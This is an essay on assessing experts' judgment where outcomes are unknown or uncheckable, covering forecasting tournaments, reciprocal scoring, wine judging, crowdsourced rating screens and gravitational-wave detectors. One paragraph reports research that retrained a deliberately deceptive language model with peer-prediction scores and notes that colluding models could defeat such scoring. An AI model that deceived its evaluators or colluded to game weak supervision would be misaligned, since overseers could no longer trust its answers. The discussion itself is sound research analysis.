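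The proliferation experts' average 25-year forecasts were higher than the non-experts' for Pakistan (71% against 51%) and North Korea (72% against 52%), both of which went on to test nuclear weapons. The experts were not simply more alarmed, because they also gave lower probabilities to most of the countries that never tested one, such as Taiwan (1% against 7%). One exception was Iran, which they put at 52% and the non-experts at 46%.

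The experts' advantage also lasted. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts by the chance that a randomly chosen country that went nuclear had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen country that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The experts' score fell only from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while the non-experts' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, both groups did worse even at five years, and their scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

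One of the commentators, Daniel Treisman, suggests that the difference lies in how regular the causes are. A country needs certain technology and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can learn what they are. Borders change for many reasons, and someone who understands secession in Canada may know little about Sudan. Expertise should help most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them.

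This fits Kahneman and Klein's condition that the environment must be regular, but it fits less well with their condition about feedback. The experts can have had hardly any feedback on 25-year forecasts, and few countries have ever acquired nuclear weapons. They presumably reasoned from what they knew about the causes, much as an engineer can judge a new kind of bridge. If so, forecasters can remain accurate over a longer horizon when the same causes continue to operate and they understand those causes.

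The evidence is thin, however. Only three countries in the study became declared nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical test compares the groups on 126 combinations of country and period, but the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for Pakistan are hardly independent of one another. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and say they chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a chance of doing well. The study also compared experts with non-experts as groups, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who did best at five years also did best at 25.

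The 1997 group also gave probabilities that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| By | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack had happened by 2022, so the experts scored better on the first two rows. But their forecasts for later dates are almost the same as everyone else's, so their better record gives no reason to raise or lower the estimate for 2097. Their lead also depends on a single outcome, because they would have scored worse than the others if there had been a nuclear attack before 2007.

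Comparing forecasts over different periods gives a hint about the longer ones before they resolve. If the risk is the same in every period, an 11% risk over 25 years compounds to about 37% over 100 years, close to the experts' 40%. The others' 18% compounds to about 55%, well above their 42%. They may have expected the world to become safer, but people also tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates, and the study found the same tendency in other forecasts. Checking for consistency can expose a mistake in someone's reasoning, but a consistent forecaster can still start from the wrong figure.

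### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on a question if nobody will score the answer in their lifetime. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying them for predicting each other's forecasts. The organiser recruits people with good records and divides them into two teams that can't communicate. Everyone answers the same question, and the organiser pays each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. This can be done within days, even if the question is about 2100.

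The idea is that a forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully can best predict that team's answer by studying the question carefully too. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. With no effort they would say zero, after a quick search 100 million, and after serious work 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three agree, they can win with any of these answers, and zero takes the least effort. But if Anna always does the serious work, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, they have to do it too to win.

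The example assumes that everyone who works hard reaches the same answer. If Anna's research leads her to 500 million but she expects the other team to repeat a popular estimate of 100 million, she earns more by saying 100 million. Similarly, if the company paid its biologists to predict another panel's choice, and they knew the panel overrated fashionable methods, they would earn most by choosing the fashionable plan. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records won't expect such biases in each other. They also recommend large teams, so that if one person knows something, someone on the other team probably knows it too. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5%.

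Their first study tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021, they asked people on Prolific to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including Covid cases, oil prices and the temperature in Sydney. After excluding careless or inconsistent respondents, they had 1,284 participants in three randomly assigned groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference.

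On the main measure, where lower numbers mean smaller errors, the median score was −0.53 for people rewarded for accuracy, −0.52 for those rewarded for matching the panel, and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, people rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than those rewarded for matching the panel, at −0.61 against −0.51. The 17 superforecasters did better than all three groups on both measures, though their lead over people rewarded for accuracy wasn't significant on the second.

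This shows that reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring. But the superforecasters in the study were competing for an accuracy prize, so people trying to match them were aiming at forecasts that would be scored against real outcomes. On a question about 2100, nobody on either team can earn anything for being right.

The second study used the method on questions that nobody could check. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many would die under each of 13 policies, such as a federal mask mandate or closing schools. The difference was their estimate of how many lives each policy would save. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to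 save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year.

Karger and colleagues treat the agreement as a sign that the estimates are stable. The agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are correct, because both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports. The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported almost 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but the country reported almost 317,000 in the first nine months. The ranking of policies could still be roughly right, and some later research supports parts of it, such as the small benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders.

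### Forecasters who predict others well

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also predicted each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

If predicting other people's forecasts is a sign of good judgment, this is a reason to believe the lower figures. A good forecaster has to understand the arguments on both sides, and someone who understands them can probably predict how many people those arguments will convince.

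A less flattering explanation is that people guess others' views partly from their own. Estimates of extinction risk can't go below zero, but a few can be very high, so the people furthest from the median mostly have high estimates. If they expect others to think as they do, they will predict the group's estimates badly, however well they have judged the risk. Superforecasters may also be better at predicting others' estimates because they have more experience of tournaments, in which case the result would partly repeat the known difference between them and the experts.

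Results on the 38 resolved questions are some evidence against the first explanation. If people who predict others well give lower estimates because they are better forecasters, accurate forecasters should also tend to give lower estimates. There was no sign that they did, but a short test among similar people could easily miss such a tendency.

### A method that also needs a track record

Reciprocal scoring can be used without knowing the real outcome, but researchers still need a reason to trust it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call it a silver standard, with real outcomes as the gold standard. They say such measures are credible only if they reduce noise, reduce bias, or help to predict objective facts. To show that a measure predicts facts, researchers have to test it on questions whose answers become known, as in the study of oil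 prices and temperatures.

The original problem about experts then applies to the scoring method too, as it does to the weights that analysts derive from seed questions. A tournament organiser wants to know whether a method that works on checkable questions can be trusted on questions about 2100. Scoring it with another method that needs no answers would only raise the same question about the second method.

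The method is still useful because researchers can test it on questions one year away, then five, then ten, and each success gives them more reason to trust it at the next horizon. It can also increase effort, even if it reveals nothing about skill. In the first study, the median participant spent about 44 minutes on the survey when rewarded for matching the panel and 37 minutes in the control group. The company's biologists might read the plans more carefully if their pay depended on another panel's verdict. That would support the premise that raters apply their skill to the real work, but it would not show that they have the right skill.

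Researchers on language models face the same problem when no judge is strong enough to check a model's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score models by how well their answers help to predict other models' answers to the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another's. The model whose answer it read earns the natural logarithm of the new probability minus that of the old one, so a rise from 10% to 40% earns about 1.39. The reasoning is that a well-informed answer helps to predict a less informed one, because someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong.

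Qiu and colleagues used these scores to retrain a model that they had deliberately trained to deceive, and it recovered most of its lost accuracy. They could measure the recovery because the 37,079 questions they used had known answers, which they withheld from the scoring. Their main proof that models score best by answering honestly assumes that all the models share the same expectations about how answers are related. A second proof relaxes this assumption if there are enough varied models, but neither proof covers models that collude. In the training experiment, three of the four models that answered the questions had no instruction to deceive. If most of the models had learned the same mistake, an answer that repeated it might have best predicted the other models' answers. Success on questions with known answers doesn't show how often this would happen on questions without known answers.

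## From checkable skill to judgments of taste, quality and morals

Most forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but no later event will show whether one wine deserved a gold medal and another a bronze, or whether one essay is better than another. Researchers who want to test people's judgment of quality therefore test something closely related that they can check. They serve a judge the same wine several times and see whether the score changes, or they spoil a good design and ask people to pick out the original. Drawing a conclusion about quality from those results is more difficult than running the tests.

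### The same wine three times

Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, analysed four years of results from a test of judges at a wine competition. Each panel of four experts tasted a series of 30 wines, in which the organisers had hidden three samples from the same bottle. Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year. The three samples deserved the same score, so the judges' consistency could be checked without knowing how good the wine was.

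Only about 10% of the judges kept their three scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked, so their scores were probably least dependable for the wines that might win medals.

Hodgson and Jing Cao later turned the repeated samples into a formal test in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges* (2013). They defined "similar" scores in several ways and calculated how likely a judge was to meet each definition by chance. Few judges at the competition passed. Many who failed had extensive professional experience in the wine industry, so choosing judges by their careers would have let in a good number who couldn't repeat their own scores.

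Wine judges' scores still agree to some extent. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reports that most correlations between pairs of judges who rated the same wines at the 2019 California State Fair were between 0.3 and 0.7. If every pair correlated at 0.5, the average score of a four-judge panel would correlate at 0.8 with that of another such panel, so a panel's average can be fairly repeatable even when individual judges' scores are not.

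But judges can agree for reasons that have little to do with the taste of the wine. Bodington notes that the fair's forms list each wine's grape, vintage, alcohol and sugar beside the space for the rating, so two judges who are prejudiced against the same grape could both give the wine a low rating. He also cites an experiment in which judges rated New Jersey wines higher when they believed the wines came from California.

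Inconsistency limits how good a judge can be. If a judge scores the same wines twice and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.5, her scores can't correlate above about 0.71 (√0.5) with any fixed standard of quality. But consistency isn't enough, since a judge who gave every wine 85 points would be consistent but useless. A UC Davis summary of a 15-year study of Australian tasters mentions earlier findings that experienced, confident judges are both highly reliable and highly discriminating, meaning that they also give different wines different scores. Such a judge could still have bad taste, for example by reliably giving the highest scores to the sweetest wines.

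The people who run competitions seem to understand that passing a test of a checkable skill doesn't show good judgment. The California State Fair once required its wine judges to pass a qualification exam. In *Observations on Wine Judging*, Pucilowski (2019), who was the fair's chief judge, says the exam tested consistency and was never meant to show whether people were good judges, which he doubts any exam could do. After eight to ten years of testing, he also concluded that none of the judges, including himself, is very consistent.

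Reliability may not carry over even between very similar tasks, such as scoring one wine and scoring others of the same grape. *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine* (2017) tested whether tasters who scored a repeated wine reliably would also score five other wines of the same grape reliably. Randomly chosen members of the American Association of Wine Economists tasted one Sauvignon Blanc and one Pinotage three times each, and five other wines of each grape once each. Since nobody tasted the other wines twice, reliability on them presumably means agreement with the other tasters. The results largely supported the hypothesis for Sauvignon Blanc, but barely did for Pinotage. The suggested reasons are that Sauvignon Blanc has a simpler structure and that the more complex Pinotage may have tired people's palates.

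### Telling two wines apart

Detecting a difference is a separate skill from scoring consistently, and is closer to what Hume's tasters did when they noticed the leather and the iron. Roman Weil, a professor of accounting, tested this skill with a triangle test. He gave each taster three unlabelled glasses, two of which held the same wine, and asked which was the odd one out. Someone who guesses is right a third of the time. Weil then asked the tasters which of the two wines they preferred, and looked at the answers of those who had found the odd glass.

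*Can non-experts distinguish anything about wine?* (2016) summarizes Weil's experiments. In one, 593 people, mostly amateurs, tasted pairs of wines that differed only in vintage. The critic Robert Parker had rated one vintage excellent or better and the other average or worse. Tasters found the odd glass 41% of the time, according to *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better* (Goldstein, 2008). They clearly beat chance only on a pair from Bordeaux, where a separate group of professionals did slightly better than the amateurs. Tasters who found the odd glass did not consistently prefer the vintage Parker rated higher in any of the pairs.

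In another experiment, 855 people compared ordinary wines with the same producers' more expensive reserve bottlings. They told the wines apart more often than chance would predict in six of 13 comparisons, but those who succeeded showed a consistent preference in only two. They preferred a $26 Californian chardonnay to the $13 version, and a $56 Bordeaux to the same château's $200 wine.

This is weak evidence that people who can taste a difference don't share the critics' view of which wine is better, because most of the people who found the odd glass in the vintage experiment were probably guessing. If 12% of tasters could really tell the wines apart and a third of the rest guessed correctly, about 41% would have found the odd glass. Only about 28% of that group would have detected a difference. Even if all of those preferred the better vintage and the lucky guessers split evenly, about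 64% of the successful group would have preferred it. Between 21 and 60 people succeeded on each pair, and among 40 people 64% is not statistically significant, so Weil could have missed even a perfect relation between detecting the difference and agreeing with Parker.

Repeating the triangle test would help a great deal. Someone who is guessing has only a 1 in 243 chance of finding the odd glass five times in a row, so the preferences of people who do it would be worth knowing.

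*Can non-experts distinguish anything about wine?* raises a different objection, that Weil asked people which wine they liked, not which was of higher quality. Its author can recognise the marks of good champagne but doesn't enjoy them, and prefers sparkling wines from elsewhere. An employer writing instructions for raters must also choose between asking "Which essay do you prefer?" and "Which essay is better?" The same person may answer the two questions differently, and a test could predict one answer but not the other.

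Weil's experiments don't show whether people with sharper palates give more consistent scores, because he didn't ask anyone to score the same wine repeatedly. The judges in Hodgson's study did so, but they weren't given triangle tests. A competition like Hodgson's could test this with little extra effort by giving its judges a few triangle tests on the morning before they start.

*Debunking Critics' Wine Words* (Weil, 2007) reports that drinkers did no better than chance at matching a critic's descriptions to the wines. The drinkers may have lacked skill, or the critic's words may not describe anything other people can taste. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a match counted as correct only if it agreed with the critic.

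### Designs with a deliberate fault

The best-known test of taste in pictures is the Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test, which Götz, Lynn, Borisy and Eysenck introduced in 1979. Karl Otto Götz, a German abstract painter, drew pairs of abstract designs, one that he considered harmonious and one with faults he had added deliberately. A group of artists confirmed his choices, so the correct answers rest on artists' judgment. People taking the test say which design in each pair is more harmonious, regardless of which they prefer.

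Part of the answer key is a matter of fact, since Götz knew which version he had altered. The rest is opinion, because he and the artists thought the alterations made the designs worse. On a test of 50 pairs, someone who couldn't see any difference between the designs would get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who saw every difference but found the altered versions more harmonious would get none right, despite having the better eye.

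The artists' agreement does count for something, though less if they had all learned the same rules of composition.

A 2018 meta-analysis by Myszkowski, Çelik and Storme found a correlation of about 0.3 between intelligence and scores on tests of visual taste, including this one. That makes sense if such tests partly measure how carefully people compare two pictures, but it isn't evidence that high scorers are better judges of a painting they have never seen. To show that, a researcher would need an independent measure of who judges new paintings well. The obvious candidate is agreement with art experts, but that is already built into the answer key.

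Corradi and colleagues (2020), in *A New Conception of Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity*, argue that better test items would not solve the problem, because the mistake is to assume a correct standard of taste. They propose measuring how strongly a person's liking depends on a particular feature, such as symmetry or complexity. In their experiments, people differed greatly in this, and the differences had no clear relation to intelligence, personality, or knowledge of art. People gave different weights to the same features, much as one biologist cared most about novelty and the other about feasibility. The new measure does not identify people with better taste, but it might help a magazine find a picture editor whose taste resembles its readers'.

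### Screening listeners and readers

Engineers use such tests when they measure how good a telephone connection sounds. A company plays recordings to listeners, who rate each one from bad to excellent. Recommendation P.808 of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that sets telephone standards, describes how to do this with crowdworkers at home. The organisers test the workers' hearing and check their equipment. They also include recordings of known quality, as well as trap items in which a voice interrupts and tells the listener to select a particular rating.

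To see whether this works, researchers compare the crowd's average ratings with those of listeners in a laboratory. Naderi and Cutler, who published an open-source implementation of P.808 in 2020, found close agreement. In 2015, Naderi and colleagues compared several kinds of trap in *Effect of Trapping Questions on the Reliability of Speech Quality Judgments in a Crowdsourcing Paradigm*. Ratings came closest to the laboratory's when the voice explained that good answers mattered to the researchers before asking for a specific response. They suggested that this message made workers feel their work was valuable. If so, some of the benefit came from persuading people to listen more carefully, and would have appeared even if the researchers had discarded no ratings.

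Speech ratings are a favourable case because the phone company wants to know how ordinary listeners hear the connection. The average opinion of people who can hear and are paying attention is then the right answer, more or less by definition. Raters don't need refined taste, so it is nearly enough to screen out people who hear poorly or aren't paying attention. The case of the company with two research plans is less favourable, because the average biologist may be wrong about which plan will produce a drug.

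Judging translations falls somewhere between checkable skill and taste. In *Can Machine Translation Systems Be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone*, Graham, Baldwin, Moffat and Zobel (2017) had crowdworkers rate translations on a 100-point scale, and hid deliberately damaged copies of some translations among them. They discarded the ratings of any worker who didn't reliably score the damaged copies lower than the originals. Strict and generous workers could both pass, because they only had to be consistent with their own scores and didn't have to agree with an expert. The remaining ratings put the translation systems in much the same order as an earlier official evaluation.

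That is good evidence that the screen removes useless ratings. The case for calling the damaged copies worse is stronger than it is for Götz's altered designs, because a sentence with the wrong words has lost part of its meaning. But a reader who notices when a sentence makes no sense may still miss a fluent mistranslation. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in translations from an annual competition. The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the competition's crowdworkers, and clearly preferred human translations. Some of the difference may come from the method, since marking individual errors makes people read more closely than giving an overall score does.

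### Sixteen annotators out of twenty

The speech and translation studies mostly measure how screening changes average ratings. *Knowing Your Annotator* (Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues, 2023) examines more directly whether individuals who do well on a checkable task also do well on a judgment without an answer key.

The researchers tested ten experts (research staff and master's students at the University of Malta) and ten crowdworkers. Each person turned a mouse wheel to track the changing brightness of a green screen for one minute, then did the same for the changing pitch of a tone. The researchers had programmed both signals, so they knew the right answer at every moment. For the target judgment, everyone used the mouse wheel to record how engaged the player seemed in 30 one-minute clips from shooting games.

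Barthet and colleagues measured how often two traces moved in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the traces agreed half the time. On the tests, they compared each person's trace with the real brightness or pitch, and a person passed if the average was above 0. Engagement had no true level to compare with, so they compared each person's trace with the median trace of the other people in the same group who had watched the same clips, and counted the person as reliable if the average was again above 0. The tests correctly predicted reliability for 16 of the 20 people (80%).

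The result looks very different once the two groups are separated:

| Test result and engagement ratings | Experts | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, reliable | 6 | 0 |
| Passed, unreliable | 1 | 0 |
| Failed, reliable | 3 | 0 |
| Failed, unreliable | 0 | 10 |

All ten crowdworkers failed both tests, which accounts for ten of the 16 correct predictions. Among the experts, the tests gave correct predictions for six out of ten, whereas calling every expert reliable would have been correct for nine. Calling every crowdworker unreliable as well would have given 19 correct predictions out of 20, three more than the tests.

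Across all 20 people, the correlation between passing the tests and being reliable is 0.60. Among the ten experts alone it is −0.22, because all three who failed were reliable and the only unreliable expert had passed. With so few people, −0.22 is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation can't be calculated for the crowdworkers alone, because they all had the same result. So the apparent transfer comes entirely from the difference between the groups.

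The same thing would happen in a study that mixed professors with people who had never taken a biology course. Take two groups of equal size in which test scores have no relation to the quality of target judgments, and suppose one group averages d standard deviations above the other on both. The correlation in the combined pool is

d² / (4 + d²)

which comes to 0.2 for a gap of one standard deviation, 0.5 for two and 0.69 for three, although the test would be no help in choosing among the members of either group.

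Skill may not explain the whole gap in this study. The experts worked in one room, on the same equipment, with researchers there to answer questions, while the crowdworkers used whatever they had at home. The standard for engagement also worked against the crowdworkers. The study compared each one's trace with the median of four others, so someone who followed the games perfectly would have looked unreliable if the other four turned the wheel carelessly.

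Some evidence suggests that the crowdworkers' test scores were mostly noise. The brightness and pitch scores correlated at 0.89 among the experts but at −0.29 among the crowdworkers, which wasn't statistically significant. If someone's success at following brightness doesn't predict their success at following pitch with the same mouse wheel, it is unlikely to predict much about how they rate engagement. The ten crowdworkers were the best of 25 on these tests, yet all ten failed.

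Barthet and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and say further work should look for better thresholds. The tests may still be useful for finding people whose sound is off or whose mouse is faulty. Finding out whether the tests can be used to distinguish better experts from worse ones would require testing many more experts.

### Philosophers and the order of the cases

Moral judgments have no agreed answer key, and McGrath argued that a moral expert's accuracy cannot be independently checked. But a researcher can check whether people's verdicts depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which they read a set of cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested this in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, comparing professional philosophers with other academics and with people outside universities.

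Some of the cases were versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can save them by switching the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a bystander in front of it. Many people accept switching the trolley and reject the push, but they tend to judge the two more alike if they read about the push first. If philosophical training made moral judgment more stable, the order should have affected the philosophers less.

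The order in which philosophers saw moral cases affected their judgments about as much as it affected other people's. It also influenced which general principles they endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine that causing a death as a side effect can be permissible where causing it as a means is not. In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this didn't reduce the effect. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion, or were experts on these issues, were no less affected.

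Similarly, Bodington cites a study in which knowledgeable wine tasters were more likely than less knowledgeable ones to favour the first and last wines in a sequence.

Defenders of philosophical expertise can reply that philosophers claim to be good at constructing arguments, drawing distinctions and seeing what a principle implies, not at giving the same verdicts when cases are reordered. They usually do this work over months, with critics reading their drafts. An order effect could even come from an attempt to reason well. Someone who has just said that pushing the bystander is wrong may notice that the switch case is similar and judge it the same way to be consistent. A less careful person might miss the similarity and so show no order effect.

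That reply helps explain the instability but does less to justify it. If careful reasoning leads a philosopher to one principle when she sees the push case first and to another when she sees the switch case first, her conclusion still depends on an accident of ordering, and anyone who defers to her is partly relying on that accident. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the experts who said their opinions were already settled. It is stronger where philosophers offer arguments for others to examine, because a reader can assess an argument without relying on the philosopher's verdict about trolleys.

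The studies also don't show that philosophers judge badly. If there is a right answer, philosophers could be less stable than other people and still be right more often. For example, they might find the right answer 80% of the time when they see the cases in one order and 60% in the other, while other people find it 55% of the time in both. An organisation that collects moral judgments can deal with the instability without knowing who is right, by giving the cases to different people in different orders and averaging the results.

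### Removing bad raters and finding good ones

The evidence for screening is strongest when it is used to catch people who aren't paying attention or can't perceive what they are rating. Suppose a fifth of the people comparing pairs of essays choose at random, and the rest pick the better essay 60% of the time. The whole group is then right 58% of the time, and a perfect attention check would raise that to 60%. To raise it further, screening would have to distinguish attentive raters with good judgment from attentive raters without it, and neither the trap items nor the damaged translations have been shown to do that.

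On some pairs, most attentive raters will be wrong. If 60% of them choose the worse essay because it is longer, removing the people who choose at random increases the share of votes for the worse essay from 58% to 60%. A reward model trained on the screened labels would then learn to favour length slightly more than one trained on all the labels.

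## Whether test questions resemble the real work

Even if the 50 questions measure a skill that the company needs for choosing between its research plans, the company must still assume that the biologists use the skill on the plans as they did on the questions. That assumption is easiest to believe if the test and the work look alike to the person doing them, but they usually look quite different.

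### Memory, single answers and recognition

The field has already settled most checkable questions, so an expert may simply remember the answer. For example, a biologist might be asked which of two published findings failed to replicate. Before anyone had repeated the experiments, a biologist could answer only by judging the methods and sample sizes, which is close to judging a plan. A biologist who has read about the failed replication can answer without thinking about the methods.

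Memory can hide large differences in judgment. Suppose one biologist remembers the answers to 40 of the 50 questions and reasons her way to the right answer on 60% of the other ten, for a score of 46. A second biologist remembers only 30 answers but reasons his way to the right answer on 80% of the other 20, so he also scores 46. He is probably the better person to ask about the company's two plans, because nobody has carried them out and there are no results to remember, but the company can't tell this from the scores.

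Test questions also have one right answer, so a rater who knows this can stop looking once she finds it. If the company asks which control an experiment lacks, the biologist knows that one is missing and that it matters. When she compares two real plans, nobody tells her whether either has a fault. She may find a missing control in one and a hopeless timetable in the other, and then she has to decide which is worse. Someone who is excellent at finding faults can still be poor at judging how much they matter.

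Some questions with one answer still require weighing evidence, such as whether a drug will pass its next trial. But people who write tests tend to choose questions that a single fact settles, because then nobody will dispute the answer key.

Raters may also recognise the checkable questions and take more care over them. Employers try to prevent this by hiding these "gold questions" among ordinary ones, but any employer has only a limited stock of them. In *All That Glitters is Gold*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018) used data from a real crowdsourcing platform to show that crowdworkers who cooperate can exploit this weakness to detect gold questions. They report that randomising the questions or generating them automatically doesn't reliably prevent detection.

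Recognising the gold questions doesn't necessarily make workers do worse on the rest. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, a later version of the study, found that workers who knew which questions were probably gold spent more time on those without neglecting the others, and the overall quality of their work rose. But if the extra time improved their gold answers, their gold scores would still overstate the quality of their other work.

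An expert may spot a gold question without help. If she has spent the morning on difficult comparisons and then sees a pair in which one plan is absurd, she can guess that the pair is a test.

### What a golden question has to be

The 2025 paper on golden questions by Liu and colleagues builds the assumption about effort into the Bradley–Terry formula, by multiplying the difference in scores by each annotator's level of commitment, θ. If one response deserves a score d points higher than the other, the annotator picks it with probability

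P = 1 / (1 + exp(−θd))

Here θ runs from 0, for someone who answers by tossing a coin, to 1, for full commitment. The company can't observe θ, so it estimates θ as the value that makes the annotator's answers to the gold questions most probable, and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. The model uses a single θ per annotator for both gold and ordinary questions, so it assumes that people work equally hard on both.

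Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions should be ones whose answers are certain. If d is 4, a fully committed annotator is right 98% of the time, so ten questions are enough to distinguish her easily from someone tossing a coin. If d is 0.2, she is right only 55% of the time, and her answers to ten questions reveal almost nothing about her effort. Liu and colleagues add that it is hard to say what a correct answer to a controversial question would be.

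They also conclude that gold questions should have the same format as the other questions and come from the same distribution. Otherwise annotators could identify the gold questions, which affect their pay, and save their effort for those.

It is hard to find test questions that have certain answers and also resemble the ordinary work when that work is contested. If most pairs of answers in the queue are close calls, a pair with a certain answer lacks the uncertainty that makes the work difficult. Employers need experts mainly for the pairs that aren't obvious. Liu and colleagues give examples of pairs they consider too uncertain, including two answers about the history of the bed that both run from simple platforms to modern mattresses.

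The way they select gold questions makes the difference larger. A reward model scores all the pairs, and they use the ones it is most confident about. In most of the six preference collections they tried, the model matched the recorded preference on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. That is good evidence that those pairs have clear answers. But the test then consists of pairs that an existing model already judges well, so a rater with better judgment than the model has little chance to show it. The paper suggests that human experts could check the selection, which would remove wrong answers but wouldn't make the questions harder.

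The most certain questions may not be the best for measuring effort. In the experiment with 90 annotators, a reward model put the probability of the preferred answer above 99.99% for both gold questions. That makes d at least 9.2 in the formula, so an annotator with half the full commitment would still be right 99% of the time, and only people who were hardly trying would be likely to fail. The best value of d for telling full commitment from slightly less is about 2.4, at which a fully committed annotator is right 92% of the time. In the paper's other version of the model, where an annotator either tosses a coin or labels with full care, more certainty is always better. The right choice depends on whether careless annotators stop reading or just read a little less closely.

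The annotators who got both gold questions right were correct on 92.2% of the seven other comparisons, and those who missed at least one were correct on 81.1%. Among other annotators, who saw the same two gold questions with an added instruction to pick a certain response, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Liu and colleagues had chosen the seven comparisons for clarity too, keeping only pairs in which a reward model scored the accepted answer above 90%. The results show that people who are careful with very clear questions also tend to be careful with fairly clear ones.

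An employer can partly avoid the conflict between the two requirements by using questions whose answers it knows from information the rater doesn't have. Suppose it finds two old plans that other laboratories have carried out, one of which failed because of a problem a good reader could have foreseen. The employer knows which plan failed, but to a biologist who hasn't heard the results, the pair looks as contested as any other. A reward model's prediction for the pair might well be uncertain, in which case the method in the paper would leave it out.

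### Weber's gravitational-wave detectors

Physicists have a similar problem when they test an instrument on a signal they can produce and then rely on it to detect one they can't. The test is usually uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives the example of checking whether a new spectrometer reproduces the known lines in the spectrum of hydrogen.

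In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, a kind of radiation predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity, using large aluminium bars that a passing wave should set vibrating. According to *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (Franklin, 2010), Weber reported waves about 1,000 times as often as calculations from Einstein's theory implied, and six other experiments found none. Weber's critics injected pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his method of analysis.

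The sociologist Harry Collins, who interviewed the physicists during the dispute, argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that these pulses need not have settled it. A good detector is one that gives correct results, but nobody could say which results were correct without knowing which detectors were good. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. It is easy to escape when people agree on what a working instrument should do. Collins had also studied people building a type of laser, and everyone agreed that a working one could vaporise concrete, but physicists did not agree on what a working gravitational-wave detector should find.

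An artificial pulse is a valid test of a detector only if the detector responds to it as it would to a real gravitational wave, and Collins pointed out that someone could deny that it does. He thinks Weber could have defended his results for longer if he had refused to accept the pulses as a test. Other physicists had calibrated detectors with gravity, in some cases by rotating dumbbells near the detector. Collins says Weber could have rejected those tests too, because the changing pull of a nearby weight is not a gravitational wave.

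The company's problem is circular in the same way. A good judge of research plans picks the better plan, but the company would need a good judge to know which plan is better.

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, replied that physicists can give and test reasons for thinking that an artificial signal resembles the real one. He calls the Weber case unusual in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. He says the resemblance is clear in most experiments, and that physicists go to considerable trouble to establish it when it is doubtful.

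Weber suggested that his bars might be unusually sensitive because they contained stored energy that a gravitational wave could release. As Franklin recounts, Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this idea in 1973. For two months they injected pulses too small to detect, to see whether the bar would amplify them, and none became detectable. They also injected five larger pulses of equal size in a row. If the bar had been adding stored energy, the first pulse should have used some of it up and the later ones should have looked weaker, but there was no significant change. When Weber suggested that the real pulses were longer than people expected and that his method of analysis was better at finding them, his critics could point out that they had tried his method on their own data and found nothing. Drever had also searched for longer pulses without finding any.

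A defender could still have said that only a real gravitational wave releases the stored energy. Collins is right that no artificial pulse can rule this out. But the defender would be proposing an effect with no other evidence for it, and most physicists could reasonably decline to believe in it. Weber accepted artificial signals in principle. In 1977 he defended his work partly by showing that his team would detect false signals that someone occasionally injected into the data, much as an employer puts gold questions in a queue.

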